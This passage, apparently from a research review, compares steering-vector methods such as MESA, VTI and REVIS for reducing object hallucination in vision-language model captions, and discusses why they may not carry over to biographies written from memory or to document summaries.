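The clearest success among these caption results is MESA on Qwen-VL, where it almost halved the estimated number of false objects and hardly changed recall or length. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed about 4.9 false objects and 1.9 true ones for every 100 real objects, which is worthwhile unless the harm from a false object is much smaller than the benefit of a true one. Fazli and colleagues did not test MESA or REVIS, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts these results.

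VTI made Qwen-VL's captions about 15% shorter, but they mentioned nearly as many of the real objects. If false objects tend to appear late in a caption, stopping earlier could remove many of them while losing few real ones, so the shorter length may explain some of VTI's result. Comparing VTI with unsteered captions of about 70 tokens would show whether the vector does more than shorten captions.

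MESA's side effects were larger under other conditions than in the results above, which use greedy decoding. When LLaVA-1.5 sampled its words at a temperature of 0.5, MESA lowered recall from 77.6% to 73.4% and length from 99.0 to 89.2. Increasing the strength from 1.4 to 1.6 caused a significant drop in recall. Zhang and colleagues chose 1.4 as a compromise for this benchmark, so the result may be less favourable on other images. On AMBER, the hallucination score fell from 36.4 to 27.4, and the share of real objects mentioned barely changed, from 50.9% to 50.4%.

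Some of the vector's effect may come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. In one of their own tests, they trained a version using only the part of the objective that preserves the original predictions, which gives the network no reason to imitate the effects of a degraded image. Steering with that version still lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR per caption from 48.8% to 41.6%, though the full method did much better. Comparing the vector with random vectors that have an equally large effect on the model's predictions, as in Raj's protocol, would help to measure how much of the improvement is not specific to it.

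### From captions to text written from memory

A vision-language model has access to the image the whole time it writes a caption. If it mentions a chair that isn't there, its hidden states may already contain the information needed to avoid the mistake, and steering can increase the image's influence. A model writing Solvang's biography from memory has no such source, and steering can't supply a birthplace it never learned. Similarly, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that REVIS can't help when a vision-language model fails to perceive something in the image at all.

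Many of the steering vectors also depend on comparing the model with and without an image, or with a good and a bad image. Researchers can't do the same with what a model knows, because they can't remove everything it has learned about Solvang and leave the rest intact. They can compare well-known people with invented ones, as Ardoin and colleagues did, but those prompts differ in more than how much the model knows.

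Steering that adapts to each token has the same problem. The method in *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang et al.) sets the steering strength as the model writes by comparing its predictions with and without the image. This comparison isn't possible for a biography written from memory, because there is no image to remove. A probe could be used to set the strength instead, but only after the model has written the entity's first token.

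The errors also differ. When a caption mentions a chair that isn't in the image, the error resembles a misplaced entity, because a chair is an ordinary object. CHAIR's fixed list of objects has no equivalent of a fabricated entity such as the Halvard Medal. Object words also come from a small set of common possibilities, while dates, surnames and book titles can take an enormous number of forms. Suppressing "chair" may leave a correct description of the room, but a model kept from writing one invented book title can easily write another.

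The texts also differ in length. Most of the captions in these studies have about 70 to 200 tokens and describe a single scene. The answers in *Features as Rewards* contain about 64 entities, and an early mistaken revision could spoil the rest of the answer. A vector that leaves a 90-token caption almost unchanged might cause repetition, early stopping or a change of subject in an answer several times as long.

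Summaries of a supplied document are more similar to captions. The model has access to the document, and researchers can remove it to see which tokens depend on it. They can also list the facts that a good summary should contain. If an intervention worked on summaries, that would be evidence that it helps a model use a source faithfully, which is a different task from recalling facts such as where a botanist was born.
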